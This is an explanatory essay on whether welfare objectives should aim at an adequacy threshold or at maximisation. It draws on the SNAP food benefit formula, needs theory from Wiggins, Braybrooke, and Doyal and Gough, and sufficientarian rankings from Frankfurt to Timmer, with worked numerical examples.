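# Adequacy thresholds and maximisation in welfare objectives

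## What it means for a welfare objective to have a threshold

A government, a charity or the designers of a machine may have a welfare objective, which is the goal of making people's lives go well. They can aim for enough welfare or for as much as possible. For example, the managers of a public food programme can pay for a diet that meets a poor household's nutritional requirements and spend the rest of the money elsewhere. Or they can also pay for fresher, more varied and better-liked food for as long as the extra money does the household any good.

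The United States has settled this choice with a formula. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) publishes four food plans (Thrifty, Low-Cost, Moderate-Cost and Liberal) that show how to eat healthily at successively higher cost. SNAP, the federal food benefit, is based on the cheapest. According to the anti-hunger campaign No Kid Hungry (2025), officials assume that a household spends 30% of its net income on food, and the benefit covers the gap between that sum and the cost of the Thrifty plan. Fox 5 New York's *2026 SNAP benefit amounts* lists a maximum of $994 a month for a household of four in most of the country, for the year to September 2026. Leaving aside special rules and minimum payments, such a household with a net monthly income of $2,000 would receive $994 − $600 = $394, and at an income of about $3,313 the benefit would fall to zero. The formula gives no value to moving a family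 from the Thrifty plan to the Liberal one, however much the family would enjoy it. FRAC, an American anti-hunger organisation, argues that the benefit should be based on a more adequate plan, which would raise the threshold but not remove it.

### Welfare, needs and satisfiers

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person, as philosophers use the term (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Well-Being*). It differs from the goods that serve it, such as wealth, which Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) describes as valuable only as a means to something else. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in. Hedonists say it is the balance of pleasure over pain, desire theorists say it is getting what one wants, and objective list theorists name things such as friendship or knowledge that are good for a person whether or not she wants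 them. A welfare objective can set a threshold or maximise under any of these accounts. Utilitarians, who hold that morality requires the greatest total of welfare, have combined maximising with more than one of them.

A need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whatever else he or she wants, while a want is something the person would like to have. People want many things they could do without, and small children often do not want the food they need. Everyday English uses "need" more loosely. In *To Have a Need*, Colton (2023) separates goal needs, such as a smoker's need for a match, from welfare needs, such as the need for a toothbrush or a friend, which promote a certain minimum quality of life.

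Some philosophers doubt that needs matter in themselves. Brian Barry argued that "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to Y", so only the end Y matters. David Wiggins replied that some needs are categorical, meaning that the purpose of avoiding harm is already part of what "need" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, which sets out this exchange, adds that even a categorical need gives others a reason to act only while it is unmet. Someone who has just slept well still needs sleep in the general sense, but this gives nobody a reason to offer her a bed. If Wiggins is right, a need implies a minimum, which is why needs theorists often also believe in thresholds.

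The definition leaves open how high that minimum is. Elizabeth Anscombe said that people need whatever they require to flourish, a standard others find too high. Colton puts the ordinary threshold at a life that is going well, which is higher than a merely decent one. The social theorists Len Doyal and Ian Gough define serious harm as a fundamental disablement in pursuing one's own vision of the good, whatever that vision is.

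Needs also differ from their satisfiers, which are the goods, services, activities and relationships that meet them in a given place and time. Gough (2023), in *Sufficiency as a Value Standard*, points out that people everywhere need food and shelter but that many cuisines and kinds of dwelling can meet these needs. Within one town, one person may meet the need for recreation by listening to music while another has to go walking in the mountains. Doyal and Gough place intermediate needs, such as nutrition and housing, which support health and autonomy in every culture, between basic needs and satisfiers. For each intermediate need they look for the "minopt", the least amount that yields the optimum level of the basic need.

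The threshold, or floor, is the level at which a person counts as having enough. A person's shortfall is how far they are below the threshold, and it is zero for anyone at or above it. A woman who requires 2,000 kilocalories a day and has 1,500 has a shortfall of 500. A ceiling is a level above which further provision is excessive. Gough wants both, with sufficiency as the space between them, but one can accept a floor without a ceiling, because one can stop counting gains above a certain level without calling them bad.

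### Three uses of a threshold

Suppose x is a person's level of whatever matters and T is the threshold. The function min(x, T) equals x when x is below T and equals T otherwise, so its graph climbs in a straight line and then runs flat. Adding it up over n people gives a satiable objective, one whose value stops rising once a stated level is reached:

V = min(x₁, T) + min(x₂, T) + … + min(xₙ, T)

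The word "satiable" comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who applied it to principles whose demands people can meet completely. Edward (2022), in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*, gives Raz's contrast between "make people happy", which is satiable, and "maximise pleasure", which is not. V can never exceed n × T. It equals n × T minus the sum of everyone's shortfalls, so for a fixed group of people, maximising V is the same as minimising total shortfall.

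The capped sum contains no rule about who should bear an unavoidable shortfall. Suppose one person lacks 1,000 kilocalories, another lacks 500, and only 600 are available. Sharing them in proportion to need leaves gaps of 600 and 300, while equalising the outcome leaves gaps of 450 each. The gaps total 900 either way, so V is the same. Where people differ in how well their bodies turn food into nourishment, minimising total shortfall will favour the efficient converters and may neglect someone in great need who requires more food for the same benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on needs calls this a principle of efficiency more than one of justice, which seems right. A designer who cares about the worst off has to add something to the cap, such as extra weight for larger shortfalls.

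Satisficing is a rule for choosing that can be combined with any objective, satiable or not. The satisficer takes any option that is good enough, even if a better one is available. As Chappell (2017) notes, economists following Herbert Simon introduced it to save time and effort in searching. Slote (2024), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, defends the bolder claim that a person can rationally turn down what is better for herself because what she has is good enough. His standard example is someone who has had a good lunch and would enjoy a free chocolate bar within easy reach, but leaves it.

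Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, distinguishes two meanings of "good enough". It can mean above some absolute threshold, or reasonably close to the best the agent could do. If the situation is already above the threshold, an absolute satisficer need not improve it further, but a comparative satisficer must still make a reasonable share of the possible improvement. If nothing can raise the situation to the threshold, the absolute satisficer must do everything she can, as a maximiser would, while the comparative satisficer may do less. Hurka rejects the comparative kind for welfare understood as pleasure, because it would permit someone to relieve only part of another person's agony even when she could end it without any sacrifice.

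A threshold can also serve as a constraint. The chooser rules out every option that leaves someone below T, then maximises or minimises something else among the remaining options. For example, the designers of the Thrifty Food Plan look for the lowest-cost diet that meets the nutritional standard, and reject any diet that fails it, however much money it would save.

An example shows how far the three can diverge. A council has four ways to run a food programme for two households. It scores each household's diet on a single scale where 50 is adequate, and it assumes that higher scores are always better, even above 50.

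| Option | Household A | Household B | Total | Capped total (T = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Q | 50 | 80 | 130 | 100 |
| R | 40 | 100 | 140 | 90 |
| S | 45 | 70 | 115 | 95 |

With no threshold at all, a council that maximises the total picks R and leaves Household A at 40. The other rules give these results:

- **Maximising the capped total** permits P or Q and gives no reason to prefer either.
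- **Maximising the total under the constraint** that both households reach 50 requires Q.
- **Satisficing on the total**, with 110 as good enough, permits Q, R or S. (Setting the mark at 80% of the best available total, which is 112, gives the same answer.)

So the capped objective allows P, which the other two rules exclude. The satisficer may choose S, although Q is better for both households. It may also choose R, which leaves a household below the threshold when the council could have prevented it.

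Now suppose a budget cut removes P and Q. The capped objective ranks S higher, because 95 is greater than 90. The satisficer may still choose either remaining option. Neither option meets the constraint, so the council has no instruction until someone writes a fallback rule.

Maximising a capped total differs from satisficing because the maximiser never accepts a larger total shortfall than she has to. People confuse the two because, once everyone has enough, both can involve passing up improvements. An agent can also combine them, for instance by accepting any capped total of at least 90, but she may then leave shortfalls she could have avoided.

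### A threshold in what?

The quantity x might be kilocalories, nourishment, or how well the person's life goes overall. "Enough" can apply to any of these, and it is easy to confuse them. In *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons*, Huseby (2017) imagines a perfectly nourished person who would get a nice tan from extra vitamin D, an effect he admits is unrealistic. The extra vitamin D would not make her better nourished, but it may still make her better off.

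Researchers distinguish a nutrient-adequate diet, which supplies the essential nutrients, from a healthy diet, which also follows dietary guidelines on variety and proportion. According to Tufts University's *Key Concepts*, the healthy diet is closer to what people like to eat and to their cultural norms. A person can therefore benefit from better food even after her nutrient intake has reached the standard. Gough holds that additional calories or dwelling space eventually stop improving health, but he also allows for flourishing above the point where needs are met.

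We also cannot infer that a need has a threshold because the benefit of one satisfier levels off. A patient gains nothing from a second course of an antibiotic that has already cured her, but her need for health care may have no threshold, because new treatments keep arriving and each can do some good. An equal threshold in goods does not secure an equal threshold in needs either. If two people each get 2,000 kilocalories and one of them requires more than that, that person is still undernourished.

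When there are several needs, it again matters where the cap is applied. Gough argues that one need cannot stand in for another, observing that more education is of no immediate help to someone ill for lack of vitamin C. If designers add everything into one welfare score and cap that, plentiful education can offset the vitamin deficiency in the score. Capping each need separately before adding prevents a surplus in one from cancelling a shortfall in another, though it still allows one shortfall to be reduced at the expense of another.

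The curve can go flat for different reasons. Sometimes no more of the good is possible, as with freedom from coercion once nobody coerces you. In other cases more is possible, but someone has decided that it should not count. Huseby draws this distinction for autonomy, where a person can always have one more option to choose from. Hurka draws a similar one for happiness, arguing that a happy person could be happier but that morality does not demand it. He would not say the same of achievement. He thinks someone as talented as Bach, who could reach any plausible threshold with little effort, would still have a duty to develop his talent. If he is right, the case for a cap depends partly on what welfare consists of.

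### Written and learned thresholds, and what is in dispute

The SNAP formula is a stipulated objective because its designers wrote it down, including the threshold. People infer a learned objective from data such as choices, comparisons or ratings. Suppose a meal-delivery company records which of two meals each customer picks, fits a scoring function to the records, and plans its menus to raise the score. (Engineers call such a function a reward model when they use it to train or steer an AI system.) Nobody at the company has specified a threshold T, so whether the score levels off depends on the customers' choices and the kind of function the engineers fit to them.

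Much of the disagreement between maximisers and believers in thresholds depends on whether benefits level off. If extra provision soon stopped helping anyone, both would stop at about the same point, and the disagreement would make little practical difference. The health-care example suggests that in some areas benefits do not level off so soon.

Someone then has to set the threshold. James Griffin described a group of scholars who would rather extend their library than buy exercise equipment, even though the equipment serves a need, health, and the library only a want. He thought it would be odd to insist on the equipment. Defenders of needs answer that the people affected can help decide what they need and how to meet it, but this leaves open how they should decide.

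A threshold alone also gives no guidance about any surplus above it. Amartya Sen worried that concentrating on minimum requirements would soften opposition to inequality in general. Sufficientarians, who hold that justice gives special importance to everyone having enough, disagree about the surplus. Some say that no further question of distributive justice arises above the threshold, while others say that gains there still count, but less.

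The newest of these disputes is whether "enough" can be learned from people's choices. A customer who picks the better of two meals shows which one she prefers, but not whether the other would have been adequate. Where choices do level off, the reason may be an adaptive preference, meaning that poor circumstances have led a person to want little. A function fitted to her choices would then place the plateau below what she needs.

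## Needs theory: adequate provision as the goal

If we judge welfare by what people choose, someone who wants little because she is used to poverty can look well off. Needs theorists therefore want to judge welfare by a standard other than choice, one that does not change when people get used to hardship. Gough (2014), in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*, adds that firms and markets help to shape what people want, so we cannot conclude that those firms and markets serve people well just because people get what they want.

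Wants also have no upper limit. Economists usually assume that a consumer prefers a larger bundle of goods to a smaller one, however much she already has, and they distinguish wants mainly by what people would pay to satisfy them. Gough borrows the philosopher Henry Shue's example of an epicure who would like a little more seasoning and a starving child who would like a little water. Both have a preference, and the epicure can probably pay more. Needs theorists say that the child has a claim on other people that the epicure lacks, and they want a measure of welfare that reflects this difference.

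Needs are also easier to establish than preferences when we cannot ask the people concerned. A diabetic needs insulin even if she has never heard of it. We cannot observe what people will choose in a hundred years, but we can be fairly sure they will need clean water, shelter and a secure childhood, because human bodies and infancy will probably be much the same.

These are good reasons for putting needs ahead of wants, but they do not show that needs have a limit. Each of the main theorists has had to argue separately for a level at which a person has enough.

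### Wiggins on harm

Gasper (2007), in *Conceptualising Human Needs and Wellbeing*, gives a formula for needs that draws on work by Barry, Wiggins and the philosopher Paul Taylor. Person A needs S if A cannot achieve N without S, where N is an approved priority or a necessary condition for one. A refugee needs food because she cannot stay healthy without it, and health is a priority. She may not need food aid, because money or a job might also get her fed.

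This approach depends on what counts as a priority, and for Wiggins that is avoiding harm. In his essay "Claims of Need" he says, roughly, that a person needs something if she will come to harm without it in every acceptable future we can realistically envisage over the period in question. A patient with kidney failure needs dialysis this month if no available treatment could replace it. If surgeons can give her a transplant next month, her need for dialysis may end then. Wiggins also separates how grave the harm would be from how soon it would come, and he asks how easily something else could serve the same purpose.

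This account explains why a claim of need lasts only while the need is unmet, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold. Someone has to judge how badly a life must go before it counts as harmed, and Wiggins accepted that people's judgments vary to some extent with their time and culture.

It also covers only one meaning of "need". Gasper distinguishes between a drive or craving, a requirement for some aim, and a requirement for an aim that has moral priority. He recalls a 1990s research project in which psychologists, economists, philosophers and anthropologists switched between these meanings almost from one sentence to the next. Such switching can lead to faulty arguments. Even if everyone has a drive for status, it does not follow that anyone will suffer serious harm without a high rank, or that others must provide one.

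### Braybrooke's list and minimum standards

Braybrooke (1987), in *Meeting Needs*, set out to answer critics, many of them economists, who thought the idea of need too fluid or too narrow, or who thought preferences could serve the same purpose better. He offered a model of how people use the idea when it works well.

The model starts from a list of physical and social needs. The physical needs are a life-supporting relation to the environment, food and water, excretion, exercise, rest, and whatever else is indispensable for keeping the body intact. The social needs are companionship, education, social acceptance and recognition, sexual activity, freedom from harassment, and recreation. To test whether something belongs on the list, Braybrooke asks whether people could carry out the basic social roles of parent, householder, worker and citizen without it.

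For each need on the list, he then looks for the minimum provision that lets a given person function in those roles. This minimum differs between people, since a miner needs more food than a clerk of the same size, and between societies. A farmer in a village where people settle everything by word of mouth can be a full citizen without reading well, while a city-dweller who has to fill in forms to vote, rent a flat or see a doctor cannot. Person i has enough for need j when xᵢⱼ ≥ mᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ is the person's provision and mᵢⱼ is the minimum, so a population of n people with twelve needs has 12n thresholds. A planner could not work them all out but can group people by age, health and kind of work, as dietitians do.

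Braybrooke gives these minimums precedence over preferences. Policymakers should not leave someone below her minimum to give others more of what they merely want, but once everyone in the relevant group has reached the minimums, preferences can decide the rest. This is a constraint of the kind described in the previous section, and it partly answers the charge of narrowness, because Braybrooke does not use need to settle every question about welfare.

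The test's weak point is its reliance on existing roles. If a society lets women vote but keeps them out of every other part of politics, a woman may need very little education to do all that it expects of her as a citizen. The test would then set her minimum low because she is excluded, which should make us suspicious of the test.

### Doyal and Gough's derivation

Doyal and Gough tried to rebuild the idea of basic needs after it had fallen out of favour. The World Bank had given basic needs some priority in the 1970s, but by 1989 the economist Nicholas Stern, in a survey of development economics, asked which needs were basic, what levels counted as essential minimums and what to do if countries could not reach them. Gasper blames the idea's decline partly on muddled concepts.

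Soper (1993), in a review with the same title as Doyal and Gough's book, describes a dilemma for anyone reviving the idea. Hardly anyone will deny that people need whatever is essential to life, but that doesn't help someone design a housing policy. If a theorist specifies which provisions people need, critics will accuse her of describing her own culture's habits. Soper has several objections to the book but admires it for confronting this problem directly.

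In *A theory of human need*, Doyal and Gough (1991) argue that all people need health and autonomy and have a right to the optimal satisfaction of both.

1. **The goal is to avoid serious harm.** As the previous section explained, they mean by this a fundamental disablement in pursuing one's own vision of the good. Since people pursue nearly all their goals with or among others, Doyal and Gough also describe serious harm as an obstacle to taking part in social life.
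2. **Everyone needs health and autonomy to avoid it.** Drawing on Kant, they ask what a person must have in order to act at all, whatever her aims. She must have a body that works and a mind that can deliberate and choose. Mere survival is too little, because someone in a deep coma survives but cannot act.
3. **Certain kinds of provision support health and autonomy in every culture.** These are the intermediate needs.
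4. **People meet intermediate needs with local satisfiers**, such as a particular cuisine or style of house.

Autonomy here means being able to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. It depends on a person's mental health, her understanding of her own culture, and her opportunities to do things that matter in it. Doyal and Gough also describe a higher level, critical autonomy, at which a person can compare her culture's rules with those of other cultures, work with other people to reform her own and, if necessary, leave it. Critical autonomy requires some political freedom. It addresses the case of the woman who is expected to do little as a citizen, since she may function well in her role and still lack the means to question it.

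To show that these needs are universal, Doyal and Gough consider how people from different cultures experience the same illness. Patients may explain tuberculosis in incompatible ways, but it disables all of them. Depression is a harder case because its expression varies more, but Doyal and Gough find a common core of hopelessness, indecisiveness and lack of energy that disables people everywhere.

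The eleven intermediate needs, as Gough (2003), in *Lists and thresholds*, sets them out, are:

- clean water and nutritious food
- housing that protects the people in it
- safe conditions at work
- safe physical surroundings
- safe childbirth and contraception
- suitable health care
- security in childhood
- close personal relationships
- physical security
- economic security
- suitable education

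Roughly, the first six support health and the last five autonomy. Whether a kind of provision makes the list depends only on whether it contributes to health or autonomy in every culture, not on how much people value it. Sexual relationships are excluded because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without them. Braybrooke's list includes sexual activity, and also recreation, which has no separate entry here. Both theories start from what people require to function in society but produce different lists, so a designer who writes one of the lists into an objective is choosing between them.

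### Why a need gives someone else a duty

A list of requirements does not by itself oblige anyone to provide them, so Doyal and Gough base the obligation on the duties that every social group places on its members. It makes no sense to give people duties they cannot carry out, so a group that expects a man to work, raise children and obey the law must ensure that he has what he needs to do so. Most members of a large society never meet, so they have to support institutions that provide for the needs of strangers. Doyal and Gough extend the obligation to people in other countries and to future generations.

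This argument is clever because it starts from the idea that people have responsibilities, which critics of the welfare state also believe. On its own, though, it seems to justify only as much provision as those responsibilities require, and a man can often keep a job and look after his children while in mediocre health.

Gough also reports some experimental evidence that people favour a floor. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people choosing principles for their society without knowing their place in it would permit inequalities only where these benefit the worst off. In experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer (1992), 78% of participants, after discussion, supported a principle with a guaranteed floor, and 1% supported Rawls's. The philosopher Gillian Brock likewise expects people in Rawls's hypothetical position to choose the highest average income together with a floor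 based on needs. This helps the case for needs theory, but people who want the highest average as well as a floor think that gains above the floor still count.

Doyal argues in *Thinking about Human Need* that relativists who claim no outsider can say what people in another culture need undermine their own position. Those who defend cultural pluralism presumably think that people do better under it than under a dictatorship. To say what "better" means, they require an account of what human beings need to flourish, which they have refused to give. This argument works against relativists who recommend pluralism to everyone, but it has less force against those who don't.

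### Plural, non-substitutable and satiable

Gough says that needs are plural, that they cannot replace one another, and that people can have enough of what meets them. He contrasts this with the usual theory of preferences, in which some amount of extra wine can fully compensate a consumer for losing a little bread. He thinks needs do not work like this, though he allows a few exceptions. For example, people need more food in a cold place or when they do heavy work, so a warmer house can partly make up for a smaller dinner.

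How strict is the ban on substitution? Suppose we divide the amount of each intermediate need a person has, xⱼ, by the amount she requires, mⱼ. The strictest version would make her level of health and autonomy depend only on whichever need she is furthest from meeting:

h = min(x₁/m₁, x₂/m₂, …, x₁₁/m₁₁, 1)

If the least-met need set the welfare score, a woman with 80% of the food she requires and 50% of the housing would score 0.5, and extra food would do nothing for her. That is false, because a meal makes a hungry person better off even if her house is damp. On a weaker and more plausible version, nobody reaches the optimum until every intermediate need is adequately met, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another, but below the optimum more of anything a person lacks can help.

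The weaker version leaves planners with a problem when they cannot afford everything. If a council can repair the houses or expand the school meals but not both, it can ask which would do more for health. But if one does more for health and the other does more for autonomy, the council also has to weigh health against autonomy, and Doyal and Gough give no rate of exchange between them. They would presumably say that any such rate would misrepresent what needs are like, but the council would still have to choose.

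The claim that needs are satiable is an empirical claim about diminishing returns. Gough expects each extra unit of food, housing or childhood security to add less to health and autonomy than the one before, until more adds nothing. Some satisfiers, such as vitamins A and D, do harm in large enough doses. He admits that three of the eleven needs, all expensive to meet, fit this pattern less well. Health care fits it badly because huge sums can keep buying marginal improvements, and education and economic security have the same problem to a lesser extent.

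### An optimum for people, a minopt for provision

The needs theorists Doyal and Gough explicitly reject an absolute minimum as the standard for health and autonomy. They ask for an optimum, which they define at more than one level, and economise on the amount of provision used to reach it.

| Standard | What it applies to | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Participation optimum | Health and autonomy | Enough to choose one's activities within one's own culture and take part in them |
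| Critical optimum | Health and autonomy | Enough to question that culture, take part in politics to change it, or join another |
| Constrained optimum | Health and autonomy in poorer countries | The best that countries at a lower level of development have achieved |
| Minopt | Each intermediate need | The least provision that produces the optimum in health and autonomy |

Suppose that a child requires 12 square metres of dry, warm space at home for her housing to do all it can for her health. Doyal and Gough would not accept 8 square metres on the grounds that she would survive, and they would see no claim of need to 20. (The figures are invented.)

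Doyal and Gough measure the critical optimum by the social group with the best recent record of meeting basic needs. In the late 1980s this was Sweden, whose record they called "the only logical and moral criterion" for judging need-satisfaction in the long term. For the constrained optimum they chose Costa Rica among middle-income countries and Sri Lanka among poor ones. In 2014 Gough still thought the Scandinavian countries were good exemplars.

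Gough insists that optimising is not the same as maximising. This is right in principle, since a person who is healthy enough to take a full and critical part in society has no further claim to become as fit as an Olympic rower. But the practical measure blurs the distinction. When the standard is the best result anyone has achieved, every gain in health and autonomy counts for every country except the leader. Portugal's government would therefore act much as if it were maximising both until the country caught up with Sweden. Sweden would have no shortfall by definition, even if it could easily do better. Gough seems to see this problem, because he also allows a higher standard where one is materially feasible. That brings the optimum even closer to the most that anyone could achieve.

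He admits a related weakness, writing that the best performer's record is useful for measuring how far others lag behind but is hardly the independent moral threshold that he and Doyal set out to find. They began by asking what a person must have to avoid serious harm, which cannot be determined from Sweden's statistics.

### Does the minopt exist?

Gough describes the relation between provision and basic needs as "asymptotic", with each addition bringing less benefit until, at the minopt, more provision brings none. Taken literally, these descriptions conflict, because an asymptotic curve approaches its limit but never reaches it, so more provision would always bring a small benefit.

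A simple curve of this kind is

H(x) = 1 − exp(−x/k)

where x is the amount of provision, H is the share of the optimum that it produces, and k is a constant that sets how fast the benefits fall off.

| Provision | Share of the optimum | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| k | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| 3k | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 5k | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 7k | 99.9% | 0.1% |

No finite amount of provision produces the full optimum here, so there is no "least amount" that does. Somebody has to choose a tolerance, meaning a gap small enough to ignore. If the tolerance is t, the stopping point is k × ln(1/t), which is about 3.0k for a tolerance of 5%, 4.6k for 1% and 6.9k for 0.1%. The strictest of these standards therefore requires more than twice as much provision as the loosest.

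The choice can matter a lot. Suppose that in a town of 100,000 people, H is the share who reach full health when the clinics spend x on each resident. Spending 3k leaves about 4,980 people short of full health, and spending 5k leaves about 670. An official might reasonably stop at 5k because the town has other things to pay for. But she would be deciding that the town can accept leaving those 670 people short of full health, and she could not honestly tell them that more spending wouldn't help.

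Diminishing returns are also compatible with a true stopping point. Consider

H(x) = 1 − (1 − x/m)² for x up to m, and H(x) = 1 beyond it.

Here too each addition brings less than the last, but the curve reaches the optimum at m and stays there, so the minopt exists and equals m. The two kinds of curve are hard to tell apart near the top, because this one has already reached 99% of the optimum at 0.9m and few measures of health or autonomy are accurate to one percentage point. Shrinking benefits are therefore not enough to show that a minopt exists. Evidence is needed to decide which curve fits each need, and the answer may differ between vitamin C and health care.

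Doyal and Gough could repair the definition by stating the tolerance, for instance by defining the minopt as the least provision that achieves 99% of the optimum. For food, this would be a small concession. But they could not then locate the minopt by science alone, because the data give no reason to choose 99% over 95%. They could instead tell planners to stop where the money would do more good elsewhere. The stopping point would then depend on the budget and rise as a country got richer, and a maximiser with limited funds would already be following the same rule.

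### How high, and the same for everyone?

Gough reports two objections that the development scholar Des Gasper made in *Needs and basic needs* (1996). Gasper argues that the theory over-reaches, because Doyal and Gough derive needs from the avoidance of serious harm and then use them to justify far more, including critical autonomy and the best possible health care. Doctors can now keep very old people alive at vast cost, and he finds it morally problematic to claim this as a need, even apart from the expense. He also argues that the theory is too parsimonious, because it leaves out parts of life, such as sex and religion, that many people care about deeply but that not everyone requires to take part in society. Gasper would keep two concepts separate, a narrow one for winning agreement on minimum requirements and a broad one for describing a good life.

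Gough calls the criticism "well taken", but replies that it applies even more strongly to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, and that the distinction between ordinary and critical autonomy gives the theory a firmer basis for its two levels than Gasper allows. In a later version of *Lists and thresholds*, Gough adds Amartya Sen's point that people have to discuss their economic needs freely before they can understand them properly. This is a good defence of political freedom, since people would need it to find out what else they need. It doesn't support a right to optimal health care, so Gasper's objection still stands there. The harm argument supports a fairly low threshold, and a higher one needs a different argument.

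Soper objects that the optimum may be too high. If Swedes achieved their results by using energy at a level the rest of the world could never match, Sweden cannot be a standard for everyone, let alone for future generations. Gough answers that ought implies can, so if past industrial growth and environmental damage mean that humanity can achieve only a lower level of health and autonomy for all, that constrained optimum is the right target. He accepts that this changes the question from what people require to what everyone could have. This concession matters more in his later work, where he cites an estimate that Britain's emissions would fall by only 37% if everyone there lived on a publicly agreed minimum budget.

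Paul Wetherly, another critic, argues that a standard based on what countries have so far achieved is historically relative and therefore socially and culturally relative, which is what Doyal and Gough had set out to avoid. Gough denies that historical relativity implies social and cultural relativity. He describes the theory as "relative in time but absolute in space" because knowledge of how to meet needs improves over time, but at any given moment people in every country can appeal to the same best body of knowledge.

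The reply succeeds for the critical optimum, which applies a single standard everywhere, but it is less convincing for the constrained optimum. Suppose the best-performing country scores 90 on an index of health and autonomy, the best poor country scores 70, and another poor country scores 65. That last country's shortfall is 25 by the critical standard but only 5 by the constrained one. Two equally sick people, one in a rich country and one in a poor country, would then count as being at different distances from enough. A government may need the lower target for planning, but the sick person in the poor country still has the larger need, and a designer who records only the constrained shortfall will miss it.

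### Nussbaum's capability thresholds

Nussbaum also sets thresholds, but for capabilities, the things a person is really able to do or be. She lists ten, including life, bodily health, practical reason, affiliation, play, and control over one's environment. Like Doyal and Gough, she holds that more of one cannot make up for too little of another. She wants every government to secure a basic level of each for all its citizens, and considers it both unjust and tragic when people systematically fall below that level.

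For adults, Nussbaum makes the capability the target and lets them choose whether to use it. On this view, someone who fasts has no shortfall in nutrition, while someone who eats just as little because she has no food does. Gough concedes that he and Doyal underplayed this distinction and that adopting it would help them answer the charge of paternalism. But the distinction makes a threshold harder to check. An official can weigh two people and find them equally thin, but to learn which is below the threshold, the official also has to know what each could have eaten.

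Nussbaum says less about where the levels lie. According to Gough, this is mainly because she would leave them to national or local decision-making, out of respect for citizens who disagree about the good life. His own theory implies that a country can set its minimum wrongly, and it gives outsiders evidence to argue that it has. Under Nussbaum's approach, outsiders could object if a government left out one of the ten capabilities, but they would find it harder to show that it had set the level of schooling or health care too low.

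## Sufficiency: ranking outcomes by who has enough

Needs theorists try to establish how much a person must have. They say less about whom to help when some people will inevitably fall short, or who should get the surplus once everyone has enough. Political philosophers have taken up both questions.

The modern debate began with the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1987 that economic equality does not matter in itself. He wrote that what matters morally is "not that everyone should have the same but that each should have enough". On his view, a poor woman's life is bad because of what she lacks, and it would be just as bad if her neighbours were poor too. If everyone had enough, he thought, it would not matter morally that some had more. In Frankfurt's sense, a person has enough money when she is content, or could reasonably be content, with no more than she has.

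Frankfurt could still object to inequality because of its effects, for instance if rich people used their money to push others below the threshold. But he mostly wanted to refute egalitarians. Benbaji notes in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency* that Frankfurt left his positive case for sufficiency incomplete.

In 2007 the philosopher Paula Casal divided the view into two theses, and most later writers have followed her. The positive thesis is that it is especially important for people to reach the threshold. The negative thesis is that, among people who have reached it, no further principle of distributive justice applies. Many sufficientarians now accept the positive thesis but reject the negative one.

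### Timmer's three claims

Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, argues that Casal's theses do not show how sufficientarians differ from their rivals. He proposes that a sufficientarian is anyone who accepts all of these:

- **The continuum claim.** At least two of the ranges that matter for justice lie on the same scale, as "not enough money" and "enough money" both lie on the scale of money.
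- **The priority claim.** We have non-instrumental reasons to put benefits in some ranges ahead of benefits in others.
- **The deficiency claim.** The lower the range, the more priority it has.

The word "non-instrumental" matters because everyone accepts some instrumental thresholds. Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, imagines people who need 100 pills to be free of severe pain and could use more pills only as decoration. A utilitarian would stop at 100 pills because more would relieve no pain. A sufficientarian believes in a threshold that is important for its own sake, even if benefits above it would be real.

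The rival views differ in which of Timmer's claims they accept. Prioritarians give more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is, but the weight changes gradually, so they reject the priority claim. Rawls puts basic liberties ahead of opportunities and opportunities ahead of resources. These are different goods on different scales, so he rejects the continuum claim. Nussbaum accepts all three claims for each of her ten capabilities. But her view gives no way to choose between helping someone who lacks one capability and helping someone who lacks another.

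The definition also covers a philosopher who cares mainly about equality but gives a little extra weight to people below a poverty line. Timmer accepts her as a sufficientarian who thinks sufficiency plays a minor role. This seems sensible, since in practice the threshold's weight is what matters.

### Four rankings and an example

The three claims do not settle how much priority to give people below the threshold, or how to choose among them. Write T for the threshold and gᵢ = max(T − xᵢ, 0) for person i's shortfall, where xᵢ is her level. Sufficientarians have at least four ways to rank outcomes:

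| Ranking | Better outcome |
|---|---|
| Headcount | The one with more people at or above T |
| Total shortfall | The one with the lower sum of gᵢ |
| Squared shortfall | The one with the lower sum of gᵢ² |
| Threshold first | The one that does better on a ranking above; in a tie, the one that does better on a further rule, such as the plain sum of xᵢ |

For a fixed group of people, total shortfall gives the same ranking as the capped sum from the first section. Squaring each shortfall before adding them up gives extra weight to large ones. For example, cutting a shortfall from 8 to 7 lowers the squared total by 15, while cutting one from 1 to 0 lowers it by only 1.

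Suppose three people have welfare levels of 2, 9 and 15, the threshold is 10, and a council can afford only one of three programmes. Programme P raises the middle person by 1, Q raises the worst-off person by 6, and R raises the best-off person by 12.

| Option | Levels | People with enough | Total shortfall | Squared shortfall | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 2, 9, 15 | 1 | 9 | 65 | 26 |
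| P | 2, 10, 15 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 27 |
| Q | 8, 9, 15 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 32 |
| R | 2, 9, 27 | 1 | 9 | 65 | 38 |

P ranks first by headcount, Q by total shortfall and by squared shortfall, and R by the plain sum. A council that compares total shortfall first and uses the plain sum to break ties also picks Q.

Total and squared shortfall can rank outcomes differently. Suppose the threshold is unchanged and two people are at 2 and 7. Lifting the better-off person to 10 leaves gaps of 8 and 0, and lifting the worse-off person to 4 leaves gaps of 6 and 3. Helping the better-off person leaves a smaller total shortfall (8 against 9), but helping the worse-off person leaves a smaller squared shortfall (45 against 64).

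Headcount gives a bad result in the three-person example because it ranks a gain of 1 for someone who nearly has enough above a gain of 6 for someone who is desperate. Knight calls this the inverted priority objection. But Frankfurt had a good reason for counting heads in some emergencies. Suppose ten people each need five units of a drug to survive, and there are only 40 units. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people would save eight lives.

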